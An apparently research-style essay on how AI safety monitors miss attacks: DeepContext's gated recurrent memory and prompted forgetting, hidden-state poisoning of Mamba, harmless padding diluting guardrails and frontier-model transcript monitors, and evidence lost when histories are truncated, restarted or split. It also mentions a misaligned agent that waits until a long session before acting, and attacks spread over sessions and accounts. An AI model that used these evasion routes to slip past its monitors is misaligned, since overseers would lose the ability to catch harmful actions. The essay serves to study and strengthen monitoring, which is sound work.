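DeepContext first converts each user message into a turn embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the message's apparent intent. The conversion uses BERT, a small language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it, with extra training on safety examples. It gives more weight to words that help identify attacks. Later steps use only the embedding, not the original words.

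DeepContext passes the embedding to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. The GRU has three layers, each with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. At every turn, each layer computes two gates. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a gate as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying the hidden state by a gate keeps the entries where the gate is near 1 and removes those where it is near 0.

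Let e(t) be the embedding of turn t, and h(t − 1) the hidden state after the turn before. The GRU then computes:

- the update gate, z(t) = sigmoid(W_z e(t) + U_z h(t − 1) + b_z)
- the reset gate, r(t) = sigmoid(W_r e(t) + U_r h(t − 1) + b_r)
- the candidate state, c(t) = tanh(W e(t) + U (r(t) ⊙ h(t − 1)) + b)
- the new hidden state, h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t − 1) + z(t) ⊙ c(t)

Training sets the weights W, U and b, which then stay fixed. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

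The candidate is a proposed new state that combines the current message with as much of the old state as the reset gate lets through. The update gate, z, then sets the mix of old state and candidate. When z is 0.2, the new state is 80% old state and 20% candidate.

The classifier that gives the verdict receives two things joined together, an enlarged version of the hidden state and the current turn's embedding:

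R(t) = [φ(h(t)); e(t)]

Albrethsen and colleagues added this direct path from the current turn because the recurrent state might obscure a sudden, blatant attack. The path seems to work. On a collection of single-message attacks, which have no history, DeepContext caught every attack, and 95% of the messages it flagged were attacks. An attacker therefore gains little from making the memory forget if the final message is obviously harmful, but forgetting matters when that message looks harmless and only the earlier turns reveal its purpose.

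### How much of the old state survives?

At each turn, the GRU multiplies the old state by 1 − z. After k more turns, the share that has come straight through from the original state is

(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − z_k)

The table shows this share when z is the same at every turn.

| Update gate z | After 3 more turns | After 7 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 48% | 12% |
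| 0.3 | 34% | 8% | 0.08% |

Because the shares multiply, one turn can erase most of what many others preserve. Nineteen turns at z = 0.01 and one at z = 0.95 leave 4%, compared with 82% for twenty turns at z = 0.01. With a fixed fading rate, no single turn can do this.

Albrethsen and colleagues give no gate values, so the row closest to DeepContext is unknown. It is also unclear how often the state changes. They describe encoding only the user's messages, but two example conversations also show risk scores for the assistant's replies. If replies update the state too, 20 exchanges mean 40 updates, and the share at z = 0.1 drops from 12% to 1.5%.

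Using a single value of z is a simplification, because z has a separate value for every entry in the state. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that gates give different parts of a network different time scales. Suppose 95% of the entries have z = 0.3 and the other 5% have z = 0.01. After 20 turns, the fast entries have lost almost everything, but the hundred or so slow entries in each layer still hold 82% of what they stored. That could be enough to record that a user asked for something suspicious.

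Training may not produce such slow entries. A network learns to keep early evidence only if it gets a training signal that the evidence affected a later verdict, and this signal gets weaker and noisier as the gap between them grows. Livi finds that the longest gap a network can learn to bridge depends more on how fast the signal fades than on the amount of training data. If DeepContext's training conversations were mostly short, it may never have learned to keep anything for 50 turns, even without an attacker.

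### Why the multiplication isn't the whole story

The table covers only the part of the old state that passes straight through. The candidate can also contain old evidence because the GRU computes the candidate partly from h(t − 1), so a network can keep a fact by rewriting it at every turn.

An invented example is a GRU whose state is a single number. Its reset gate is fully open, and its candidate after a neutral message is tanh(2h). If the state is 0.96, the candidate is tanh(1.92), which is also 0.96. Mixing the two leaves the state at 0.96, whatever the value of z. After 20 turns at z = 0.3, the formula gives a surviving share of 0.08%, but the state has not changed. The state can also stay at −0.96 in the same way. The network could therefore store the answer to a yes-or-no question indefinitely, with 0.96 for "this user has done something suspicious" and −0.96 for "not so far".

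This kind of memory resists gradual fading, but one strong message can still flip it if the update gate, z, is high enough. Suppose a message subtracts 3 inside the candidate's formula, which changes the candidate to tanh(1.92 − 3), or −0.79. If z is 0.3, the new state is 0.43, and it climbs back to 0.96 over the next few neutral turns. If z is 0.9, the new state is −0.62, and it settles at −0.96, which erases the evidence.

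*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows something similar in a larger, GRU-like network. A brief input to the update gate scrambled the network's state and erased what it had stored. Briefly closing the other gate can return the state to zero. The paper presents both as useful, since a memory that cannot erase anything would soon fill with irrelevant material. But the simulated network had random weights, and the experimenters applied the input directly to the gate, whereas an attacker can reach DeepContext's gates only by writing messages.

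### The prediction

The equations show that users have some influence over what DeepContext forgets, because both gates depend partly on e(t). Nobody has shown the prediction's stronger claim, that some harmless-looking messages make DeepContext lose earlier evidence much faster than ordinary conversation of the same length does.

An attacker could plausibly make the network discard evidence because of how it learns. Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. Training adjusted the gates to improve the final verdicts, without specifying which facts to keep. Ordinary users who change the subject have usually finished with the old one, so the network could reasonably learn to open its update gate when the subject changes. An attacker could then change the subject to make the network discard earlier evidence, and return to the old subject later.

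If this worked, the LLM could still act on earlier turns in its context after the monitor had lost them. A network monitor is similarly desynchronised when it deletes its record of a connection that is still open. DeepContext would be roughly as capable as a monitor that reads single messages. It might even do worse, because a long harmless stretch could leave it in a state that the classifier associates with innocent users.

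There are also good reasons to doubt the prediction. The gates depend on the old state as well as the message, so the network may have learned to keep its state once that state is suspicious. FinHarness does this with a hand-written rule, and training could produce a learned version. DeepContext's training data included more than 30,000 entries from a collection of multi-turn attacks that adapt to the LLM's replies. Training on these attacks should favor a memory that survives harmless turns.

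The attacker's control is also fairly coarse. DeepContext reduces each message to one embedding, which it uses for one memory update and also passes directly to the classifier. A message useful to the attacker would have to change the gate values a lot and still get a harmless score from a classifier that is accurate on single messages. There may be many such messages or hardly any, depending on what the embedding has been trained to encode.

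### What the published test shows

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The table compares it with three of the nine other monitors. Precision (P) is the share of flagged conversations that were attacks, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where R is recall. The false positive rates are approximate and were calculated from the published recall and precision.

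| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% |

DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, compared with 55% for GPT-5 nano, at almost the same false positive rate. It raised the alarm at turn 4.24 on average. Precision would be much lower in normal use, where attacks are far rarer than one conversation in five.

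It is less clear how much of DeepContext's lead comes from memory. The attacks were longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of 7 turns against 4, and a GRU could easily learn to keep a rough count of turns. DeepContext also beat all the other monitors on single messages, so part of its advantage must come from the encoder and classifier. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report results for a version without the hidden state, which would have separated the two effects.

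A third of the attacks came from two collections that had also supplied training data, although the conversations were different. All four authors work for Highflame, which developed DeepContext. None of the LLMs they compared it with was a frontier model.

The test provides even less evidence about long-term retention. If the alarm typically comes at the fourth turn, the network has to carry evidence across only about three turns. Even at z = 0.3, a third of the original state would remain after three turns without any contribution from the candidate. A network that forgot nearly everything within ten turns could therefore have produced similar results. The longest attack had 49 turns, but Albrethsen and colleagues don't report recall by length. They argue that long transcripts dilute the evidence for monitors that reread everything, but they didn't check whether length also weakens their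 own monitor.

None of the attackers was trying to make DeepContext forget. The attacks came from existing collections, whose creators were trying to get harmful answers out of LLMs. The results are evidence that a GRU can follow a gradual attack, but they don't test whether an attacker can make it forget.

The speed figures also need care. Albrethsen and colleagues give 19 milliseconds per turn for DeepContext on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, and the same on a much weaker T4. For Granite Guardian, they give 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another. They don't explain the difference, but the larger figure may come from runs that reread the full transcript, since the accuracy figures next to it do. DeepContext is more than six times as fast by either figure.

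### Evidence from state-space models

The closest experiments concern a type of LLM with a similar memory. Most LLMs are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier text in their context. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, carry a hidden state of fixed size instead, which makes long texts cheaper to process. After each token x(t), Mamba updates its state by

h(t) = A(t) h(t − 1) + B(t) x(t)

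The entries of A(t) lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token, so they do the same job as 1 − z(t) in a GRU.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether short phrases could make Mamba lose what it had read. They gave it a summary of a scientific paper, then one of seven phrases, then six unrelated summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first summary. Without a phrase, Mamba answered 61.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the seven phrases lowered its score by 5 to 8 percentage points, roughly half of its margin over guessing. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, answered almost perfectly with or without the phrases.

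A phrase with entirely reassuring content did nearly as much damage as a matching phrase about deletion, so the phrases didn't need to tell the model to forget anything. This makes it more likely that the text acted on the memory itself, rather than the model simply following an instruction.

The newer Mamba-2 was less affected by the original seven simple phrases, but a targeted search found others that lowered its accuracy to chance. Jamba, another newer design that combines Mamba and transformer layers, kept nearly perfect scores against all seven. However, when similar phrases came before an injected instruction, Jamba carried out the instruction 74% of the time instead of 49%. Some of that increase probably has nothing to do with memory, since a small transformer's rate also rose, from 40% to 51%.

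In *SpectralGuard*, Bonetto (2026) directly measured the retention factor, which is the largest entry of A(t). It gives the share of the slowest-fading part of the state that survives each step. With full access to the model, Bonetto searched for inputs that lower this factor and reduced it from 0.98 to 0.32. At 0.98, 82% of that part of the state survives ten steps, and at 0.32 about 0.001% does. Accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and answering questions about long texts fell by 42 to 53 percentage points.

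These two studies are good evidence that input can make a learned memory discard its contents. Neither tested a monitor, though, and the results may not apply to one like DeepContext. Mamba updates its state after every token, so even a short phrase gives an attacker several updates in a row, whereas DeepContext updates only once per message. Many of the phrases that worked on Mamba also look like prompt injections, which a guardrail's direct path should catch.

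Mamba forgets old inputs even without an attacker. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that an old input's influence on a state space model like Mamba fades exponentially, even when the fading rate depends on the input. They also fed images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while noise in the first 32 had little effect. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start than from noise at the end.

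Their proof doesn't cover GRUs, whose candidate can renew old evidence, as in the example above. A GRU's retention factor, 1 − z, can therefore understate what the network remembers, whereas Mamba's overstates it. Bonetto calculated an upper limit of more than a million tokens for the Mamba model's memory, but found that it could use at most about a thousand.

Older work shows that text can change the gate values in a network with learned memory. *Metamorphic Relation Based Adversarial Attacks on Differentiable Neural Computer* (2018) added misleading sentences to short stories and asked a network questions about them. The gate that frees memory differed most between successful and failed attacks while the network read the question, even though the question was worded the same way in both. An attack's effect on the gates may therefore appear only some time after the network reads the misleading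 text.

Untampered input can sometimes repair a corrupted state. *ARB4WM* (2026) studied agents that control simulated machines and keep a recurrent state representing their surroundings. Tampering with every second camera image still did substantial harm, but untampered images partly restored the state when they came often enough. A chat monitor that reads only user messages receives only what the attacker writes. Reading the assistant's replies or the results of an agent's actions might help, although the user can influence those too.

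### Detecting the forgetting

A sudden drop in a retention factor may itself be a useful warning. Bonetto built a detector that tracks Mamba's retention factor token by token. It reached an F1 of 0.96 against ordinary attacks and 0.84 against attackers who adapted to it.

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) trained a different detector on the outputs of Mamba's internal layers. They inserted harmful phrases into résumés, and the detector identified the altered ones with an F1 of 0.99. The F1 fell to 0.92 when the phrases had a different structure from those in training. The study used only 15 phrases, and none were designed to escape this detector.

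The operator of a GRU monitor could log the update gate in the same way. It would probably make more sense to flag high values only when they come shortly after suspicious turns, because innocent changes of subject may open the gate too.

Anyone who has the trained weights can also run a check without any conversations. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, give a condition under which a GRU must eventually forget how it started. In DeepContext's notation, for a single layer with inputs between −1 and 1, it is

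‖U‖ (r_max + ¼‖U_r‖) < 1 − ¼‖U_z‖ (1 + c_max) / (1 − k_max)

Here ‖U‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the table U. The other terms are upper limits on the reset gate (r_max), the candidate (c_max) and the share of old state that the update gate keeps (k_max). A similar condition exists for networks with several layers.

If the condition holds, two copies of the network that start in different states and then receive the same messages end up in the same state. Engineers who control machines want this, because a wrong starting value then does no lasting harm. But a monitor with this property could not distinguish a conversation with a suspicious opening from one with an innocent opening after enough identical turns, whatever those turns contained. An attacker could therefore make it discard the evidence just by continuing the conversation for long enough.

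The one-number network above can rest at either 0.96 or −0.96, so it must fail the condition. Its ‖U‖ is 2 and r_max is always at least 0.5, so the left side is at least 1, and the right side can never exceed 1.

Failing the check proves much less than passing it, because many networks that fail may still forget. Checks of this kind rely on worst-case limits, and *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) describes the existing ones for GRUs as conservative.

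### What would confirm or refute the prediction?

The risk score alone isn't enough to tell whether the memory has discarded evidence. In one of the example conversations from Albrethsen and colleagues, the score starts at 0.11, stays below 0.02 for three turns and later rises above 0.9. The score may have dropped because the memory faded, or only because the classifier rated those turns as harmless.

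A better test uses pairs of conversations. One begins with suspicious turns and the other with harmless ones, but the remaining turns are identical, including a final message that should look harmless by itself. Any difference between the two final scores must come from memory. Le Mercier and colleagues made a similar comparison on Mamba, between its state after a passage and a phrase and its state after the phrase alone. They also found that most phrases optimised to wipe the first layer's state harmed the answers less than plain phrases did, so a test should measure the monitor's verdict as well as its state.

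The prediction would be right if some harmless-looking middle sections closed the gap between the two scores much faster than ordinary ones of the same length, and recall then fell at an unchanged false positive rate. The LLM would also have to comply with the harmful request after the interruption, or the attacker would gain nothing. If the gap closed at about the same speed whatever the middle section contained, DeepContext would have an ordinary fading problem over which the attacker had no special control. If the gap stayed open throughout a determined search by people with full access to the weights, and not just on a fixed set of test conversations, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

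If the gap between the scores closes, a further experiment can test whether the gates are responsible. The tester replays the conversation but holds the update gate at values recorded during ordinary conversation. If the gap comes back, the gates were discarding the evidence. If it doesn't, the harmless messages probably outweighed the evidence by changing the candidate state, and a better gate would not have helped.

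## Does harmless padding hide harm from a monitor that reads everything?

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every turn has no gates for an attacker to open and no window for evidence to drop out of, so everything the user or the agent did stays in its input. It can still miss harmful actions, because an LLM doesn't weigh every part of a long text equally, and harmless text can reduce the influence of harmful text on the verdict.

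### How harmless text competes for attention

Transformers combine information through attention. Before giving a verdict, the model assigns every earlier token a weight that depends on how relevant the token seems, then divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. If a harmful passage has n tokens with weight w each, and there are N harmless tokens with weight 1 each, the passage's share of attention is

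nw / (nw + N)

Suppose the harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with 20 times the weight of a harmless one. It gets 67% of the attention among 1,000 harmless tokens, but only 2% among 100,000. Intruders used the same kind of dilution to hide from UNICORN. But a model computes attention separately in many units called heads, and training can make some of them very selective. A head that gave each harmful token 20,000 times the weight of a harmless one would still put 95% of its attention on the passage among 100,000 harmless tokens. So we can't tell from the formula alone how much padding weakens a real monitor.

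In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful samples in Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrails on the result, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful sample instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone lowered recall somewhat, but most of the loss came from the harmless text.

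They also examined attention inside six of the guardrails. When the text became 128 times as long, the harmful sample's share of attention fell only to between a third and a fifth of its original value, so the models stayed fairly well focused on it. Hiding the Wikipedia text from these guardrails raised recall on long inputs from 48% to 70%. Multiplying the attention on the harmful sample by eight in the heads that were best at finding it raised recall by only 6 percentage points, so weaker attention in those heads is probably just part of the explanation.

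Long harmless text may also make a guardrail less willing to flag anything. In 11 of the 15 cases, false alarms fell as well. With one setting of Qwen3Guard, recall dropped from 85% to 18% while the false positive rate dropped from 21% to 5%. A lower threshold might restore some of the lost recall. At the longest length, the other four guardrails failed to give a usable answer in 6% to 40% of cases, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors.

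A small amount of added text can change a guardrail's verdict. Many LLM systems look up documents and add them to the user's question, and *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects five guardrails. Adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions changed the verdict on the question in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage was enough to produce most of this effect. Having the guardrails reason more and instructing them to ignore the documents each helped only a little.

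Most of the changes on harmless questions were also towards "safe", which corrected false alarms. She and colleagues suggest that the guardrails may have learned to associate informative text with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated. If the first explanation is right, padding crowds out evidence and also pushes the verdict towards "safe", much as successful connections did for scanners that faced TRW.

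### Frontier models and long agent transcripts

These guardrails are small models, most of them trained on short texts. In *Classifier context rot*, Martin and Roger tested frontier models on the much longer transcripts that coding agents produce. Such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000.

They used two kinds of test. In one, they took a harmless transcript from the coding agent Claude Code and added an obviously malicious command to one of the agent's actions. The command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran an unknown program. In the other, they took transcripts from an existing benchmark, MonitorBench, in which an agent acts less obviously against the user's interests by disabling a firewall. They then added harmless transcripts either only before the harmful one or both before and after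 it.

The monitors were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure this rate precisely, so their results are more reliable for comparing one model at different transcript lengths than for ranking the models. As with the smaller guardrails, some of the lost recall could also come from the monitors flagging long transcripts less often, whether or not they contain harm.

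When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed the subtle action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. How many actions a monitor misses also depends on its miss rate in short transcripts. For example, a monitor that missed 1% of the actions in short transcripts would miss between 2% and 30% in long ones. Every model missed some attacks at this length, and none caught all the obvious commands in long transcripts.

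The models did worst when the harmful action was in the middle. In one test, a model without extended reasoning caught 5% of the subtle actions when 500,000 harmless tokens came before and 100,000 after. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got worse too, but by much less. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in prompts of about 16,000 words, where the guardrails' recall was 31 points higher for harmful text at the beginning or end than further in.

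Martin and Roger tried several remedies, and most worked better on the obvious commands than on the subtle action.

| Remedy | Obvious command | Subtle action |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning before the verdict | Usually helped | Did not help GPT-5.4 |
| A reminder after each of the agent's actions | Helped | Did not help with 300,000 harmless tokens on both sides |
| Fine-tuning on transcripts with inserted commands | Helped a lot | No significant gain |
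| Fine-tuning on invented company records that broke a spending policy | Helped slightly | Made the monitor worse |

The fine-tuning experiments used an older model, GPT-4.1, and transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens. The first training set closely resembled the test with inserted commands, so the model may have learned mainly to notice commands that looked out of place. Making the company records more varied didn't help.

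Checking the transcript several times as it grew also improved detection, because at least one check came soon after the harmful action. More frequent checks gave the monitor more chances to catch the action while it was recent.

In all these tests, the harm took up only a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect an attack spread over many steps to be harder to catch, but didn't test one. Repeated checks would probably help less against such an attack, because the evidence would never all be recent at once.

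All three models now have successors, which may not have the same weakness to the same degree. The problem also occurs outside monitoring. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that LLMs got worse with longer inputs even at tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words, and that the decline was uneven.

How much accuracy a monitor loses also differs greatly between models. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) gave seven older LLMs two runs of the same session and a rule for comparing them, and asked whether the assistant had leaked another customer's data. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy and fell to barely better than chance. The other five stayed level or improved. Results on short sessions did not predict which models would fail, so an operator who changes models would have to test the new one on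 long transcripts.

### Would a monitor do better by reading less?

If harmless text weakens the evidence, removing some of the text might help. Albrethsen and colleagues tested this with four of the LLMs they had compared with DeepContext. Each model judged the test conversations twice, once in full and once with only the last five turns.

| Monitor | F1, full conversation | F1, last five turns |
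|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of them did better with the full conversation, and two did clearly worse. Albrethsen and colleagues blame dilution. That fits the experiments with Wikipedia text, but F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms, and they don't report the two separately for this comparison. The conversations were also too short to show what happens over hundreds of turns. At least half of the harmless ones had no more than four turns, so their two versions contained the same text.

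A window also discards evidence that the monitor may need. Suppose a user mentions in the first turn that they want to read a former partner's email, then asks ten ordinary questions about recovering an account. By the eleventh turn, a five-turn window contains only ordinary questions. Albrethsen and colleagues acknowledge that a window that works for some attacks may fail for others. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, where the harmful purpose is split across requests, the monitor caught more attacks when it read the whole conversation. Full context seems worthwhile when the earlier turns explain the later ones, but a burden when they are only filler.

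A monitor can also read everything in pieces. Chen and colleagues split long inputs into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guardrail flagged any segment. For six guardrails, this raised the average F1 from 0.65 to 0.82, because a harmful sample makes up much more of a short segment than of a long text. But the false positive rate rose from 17% to 29%, since each additional segment is another chance of a false alarm. The guardrail also can't connect a statement in one segment with a request in another, so splitting has the same limitation as a window.

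### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers an LLM computes internally as it processes a text. Probes add little computation because the LLM has to compute those numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company now uses such probes in Gemini.

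The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by adding large amounts of code to a request. The table compares some of the probes with ordinary LLMs that read the same text.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
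|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 0.2% |

Probes that averaged over a million tokens missed almost every attack, even when they had learned which tokens to weight more heavily. Probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens solved this problem but raised more false alarms, flagging between 2% and 82% of harmless long prompts, depending on the design.

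The compromise design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Averaging reduces the influence of a single strange token, and using the highest result prevents text elsewhere in the prompt from lowering the score of a suspicious run. Although each run is only ten tokens long, the probe can pick up some of the earlier context because the LLM's activity at each token also reflects the text before it.

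The selected probe handles long inputs well, but it was weaker where the evidence was less concentrated. It missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42% of short attacks that another LLM had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

Flash and Pro did no worse on long attacks than on short ones, which seems to contradict Martin and Roger's results. The long and short tests used different requests, so the slightly lower miss rates on the long attacks don't show that length helped. The harm was also easier to find because it was a user's request placed at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, rather than one of thousands of actions by an agent. A monitor that catches such a request in a million tokens may still miss an agent disabling a firewall.

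### Accidental length and deliberate padding

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers added ordinary transcripts, encyclopedia articles or program code without looking for the text that would mislead the monitor most. This is a realistic model of a long working session, and even that length gives an attacker an opportunity. Martin and Roger point out that a misaligned agent could wait until late in a session before doing something harmful. It would not have to add padding, because its normal work would already make the transcript long.

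The closest test of deliberate padding used 960 prompts from NINJA, an existing attack that surrounds a harmful request with harmless text written by an LLM. NINJA is designed to make the target LLM comply, not to fool a guardrail. But six guardrails caught only 65% of these prompts on average, with individual guardrails ranging from 35% to 93%. The same padding may therefore weaken both the LLM's own refusals and the guardrail around it. Chen and colleagues, who ran the test, report no results for the same requests without padding, so it is unclear how many of the misses the padding caused.

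An attacker who tailored the padding to a particular monitor could presumably hide more harm, or hide it with less text. Against graph detectors, tailored padding hid far more than generic padding did. These studies did not test this on LLM monitors that reread everything, because none of them searched for padding designed to defeat the monitor.

The choice of harmless text made some difference in these tests, but not in a consistent direction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, text on the same topic as the harmful sample did slightly less damage than unrelated text. In She and colleagues' tests of guardrails that check an LLM's answers, related documents usually changed slightly more verdicts than random ones. An attacker would probably have to work out separately what affects each monitor, which is difficult without seeing its verdicts.

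Padding also has drawbacks for the attacker. The target LLM has to read it too, and must still carry out the harmful request competently afterwards. Someone who plants instructions in a web page controls only that page's part of the transcript. If the monitor runs at every turn, it reads each action when it is the newest, so padding can hide a single harmful act from that first reading only if it comes before the act. Martin and Roger put 800,000 harmless tokens before the attacks, and every model they tested missed some.

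## What is lost when a conversation is shortened, restarted or split?

Rereading the whole conversation helps only while the monitor still has the full history. LLM services shorten long histories, delete old logs and start each new chat from scratch, usually to save computation or protect privacy. An attacker can exploit any of these practices, and can trigger some of them at will by opening a new chat or account.

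Network monitors lost track of connections in similar ways, after a cold start or when their memory filled up. To work reliably, a monitor needed its record to match the receiving computer's. An LLM monitor can lose text that is still in the model's context, or that only the attacker still has, since attackers can save every answer. The first case is worse, because the model can act on information that the monitor no longer has. In the second, the attacker has to give the model the missing context again, where the monitor may notice it, or divide the work into pieces that make sense without it.

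The table below follows from how these services work, not from measurements.

| Event | Does the model keep what the monitor lost? | Must the attacker supply it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Yes, if the model's context reaches further back than the monitor's | No, if the model kept it |
| Summarisation | Possibly, if the model has the full text or a different summary | Sometimes |
| Timeout | Yes, if the user can continue the old conversation | No, if the model kept it |
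| New session | Only through a memory feature or saved files | Usually |
| New account | No | Yes |

### Shortened histories

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested what a monitor loses through truncation. Its simulated attackers split forbidden questions into innocuous ones, put these to a well-guarded model as separate requests, and had a weaker model without safeguards assemble the answers. The attacker could therefore keep every piece even though the guarded model retained none between requests.

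A monitor that read only a user's latest requests, fewer than 100 of them, worked well when about half belonged to the attack. When the attacker mixed in many harmless requests, the harmful ones dropped out of the set it read. The researchers then kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they were. Compared with judging every request alone, this raised the ranking score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller guardrail they had trained on such attacks. With either judge, enough harmless requests still caused many more false alarms. The test was hard, though, because the harmless users also asked about hazardous subjects, which most people rarely do.

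Summaries save more of the history but can get it wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI graded the safety notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages don't measure how often a note omitted or distorted something important. The notes do seem to help. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where users have more reason to keep things out of the notes.

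A service may also summarise a long history for the model itself. If the monitor reads the same summary, both lose the same details. If each gets its own summary, the model's might preserve a technical detail that the monitor's leaves out because it seemed irrelevant to safety. This is only a prediction, but easy to test by comparing the two summaries.

### New sessions and new accounts

When a user starts a new chat, the model normally forgets the old one, but the user can continue the same project. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about the weaknesses of a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from someone whose job is to protect the company.

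*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a slower version, in which an attacker spreads an attack over more than 50 sessions, one harmless-looking fragment at a time. Anthropic's summaries of many interactions and OpenAI's safety notes both cover multiple sessions, so the paper goes too far in arguing that existing defences stop at the end of a session. But it usefully points out that the fragments can only work together if something collects them. The attacker may do this, or the agent may do it through its own long-term memory. In the second case, the agent and the monitor are desynchronised, because the agent still has fragments that the monitor has discarded.

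Opening a new account removes even the link to the user. But the attacker may need another payment method or identity check, and Brown and colleagues note that switching between accounts may itself look unusual. They didn't measure how much these obstacles slow attackers down.

### What providers say they store

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of conversation storage for its most capable models, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. A monitor without memory evaluates each variation separately, so it cannot detect the repetition.

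By contrast, OpenAI promised eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that it would not keep their prompts or the model's responses. It acknowledged that its existing safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them, and planned to start introducing it in September.

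Anthropic announced a similar compromise on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It offers to keep the logs in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any storage. Anthropic argues in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, so by its own reasoning these customers' traffic has weaker protection in the meantime. For other customers, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the 30-day retention requirement for every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

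Google's rules depend on the model and the service. The table includes them with the others, using Google's *Abuse monitoring* for the Gemini API and Google Cloud's documentation as of November 2026 for the last two rows.

| Service | What the provider may store for safety | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, longer if flagged |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | Nothing, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse material | No fixed period given |
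| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Google's other models on Google Cloud | Prompts, once a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

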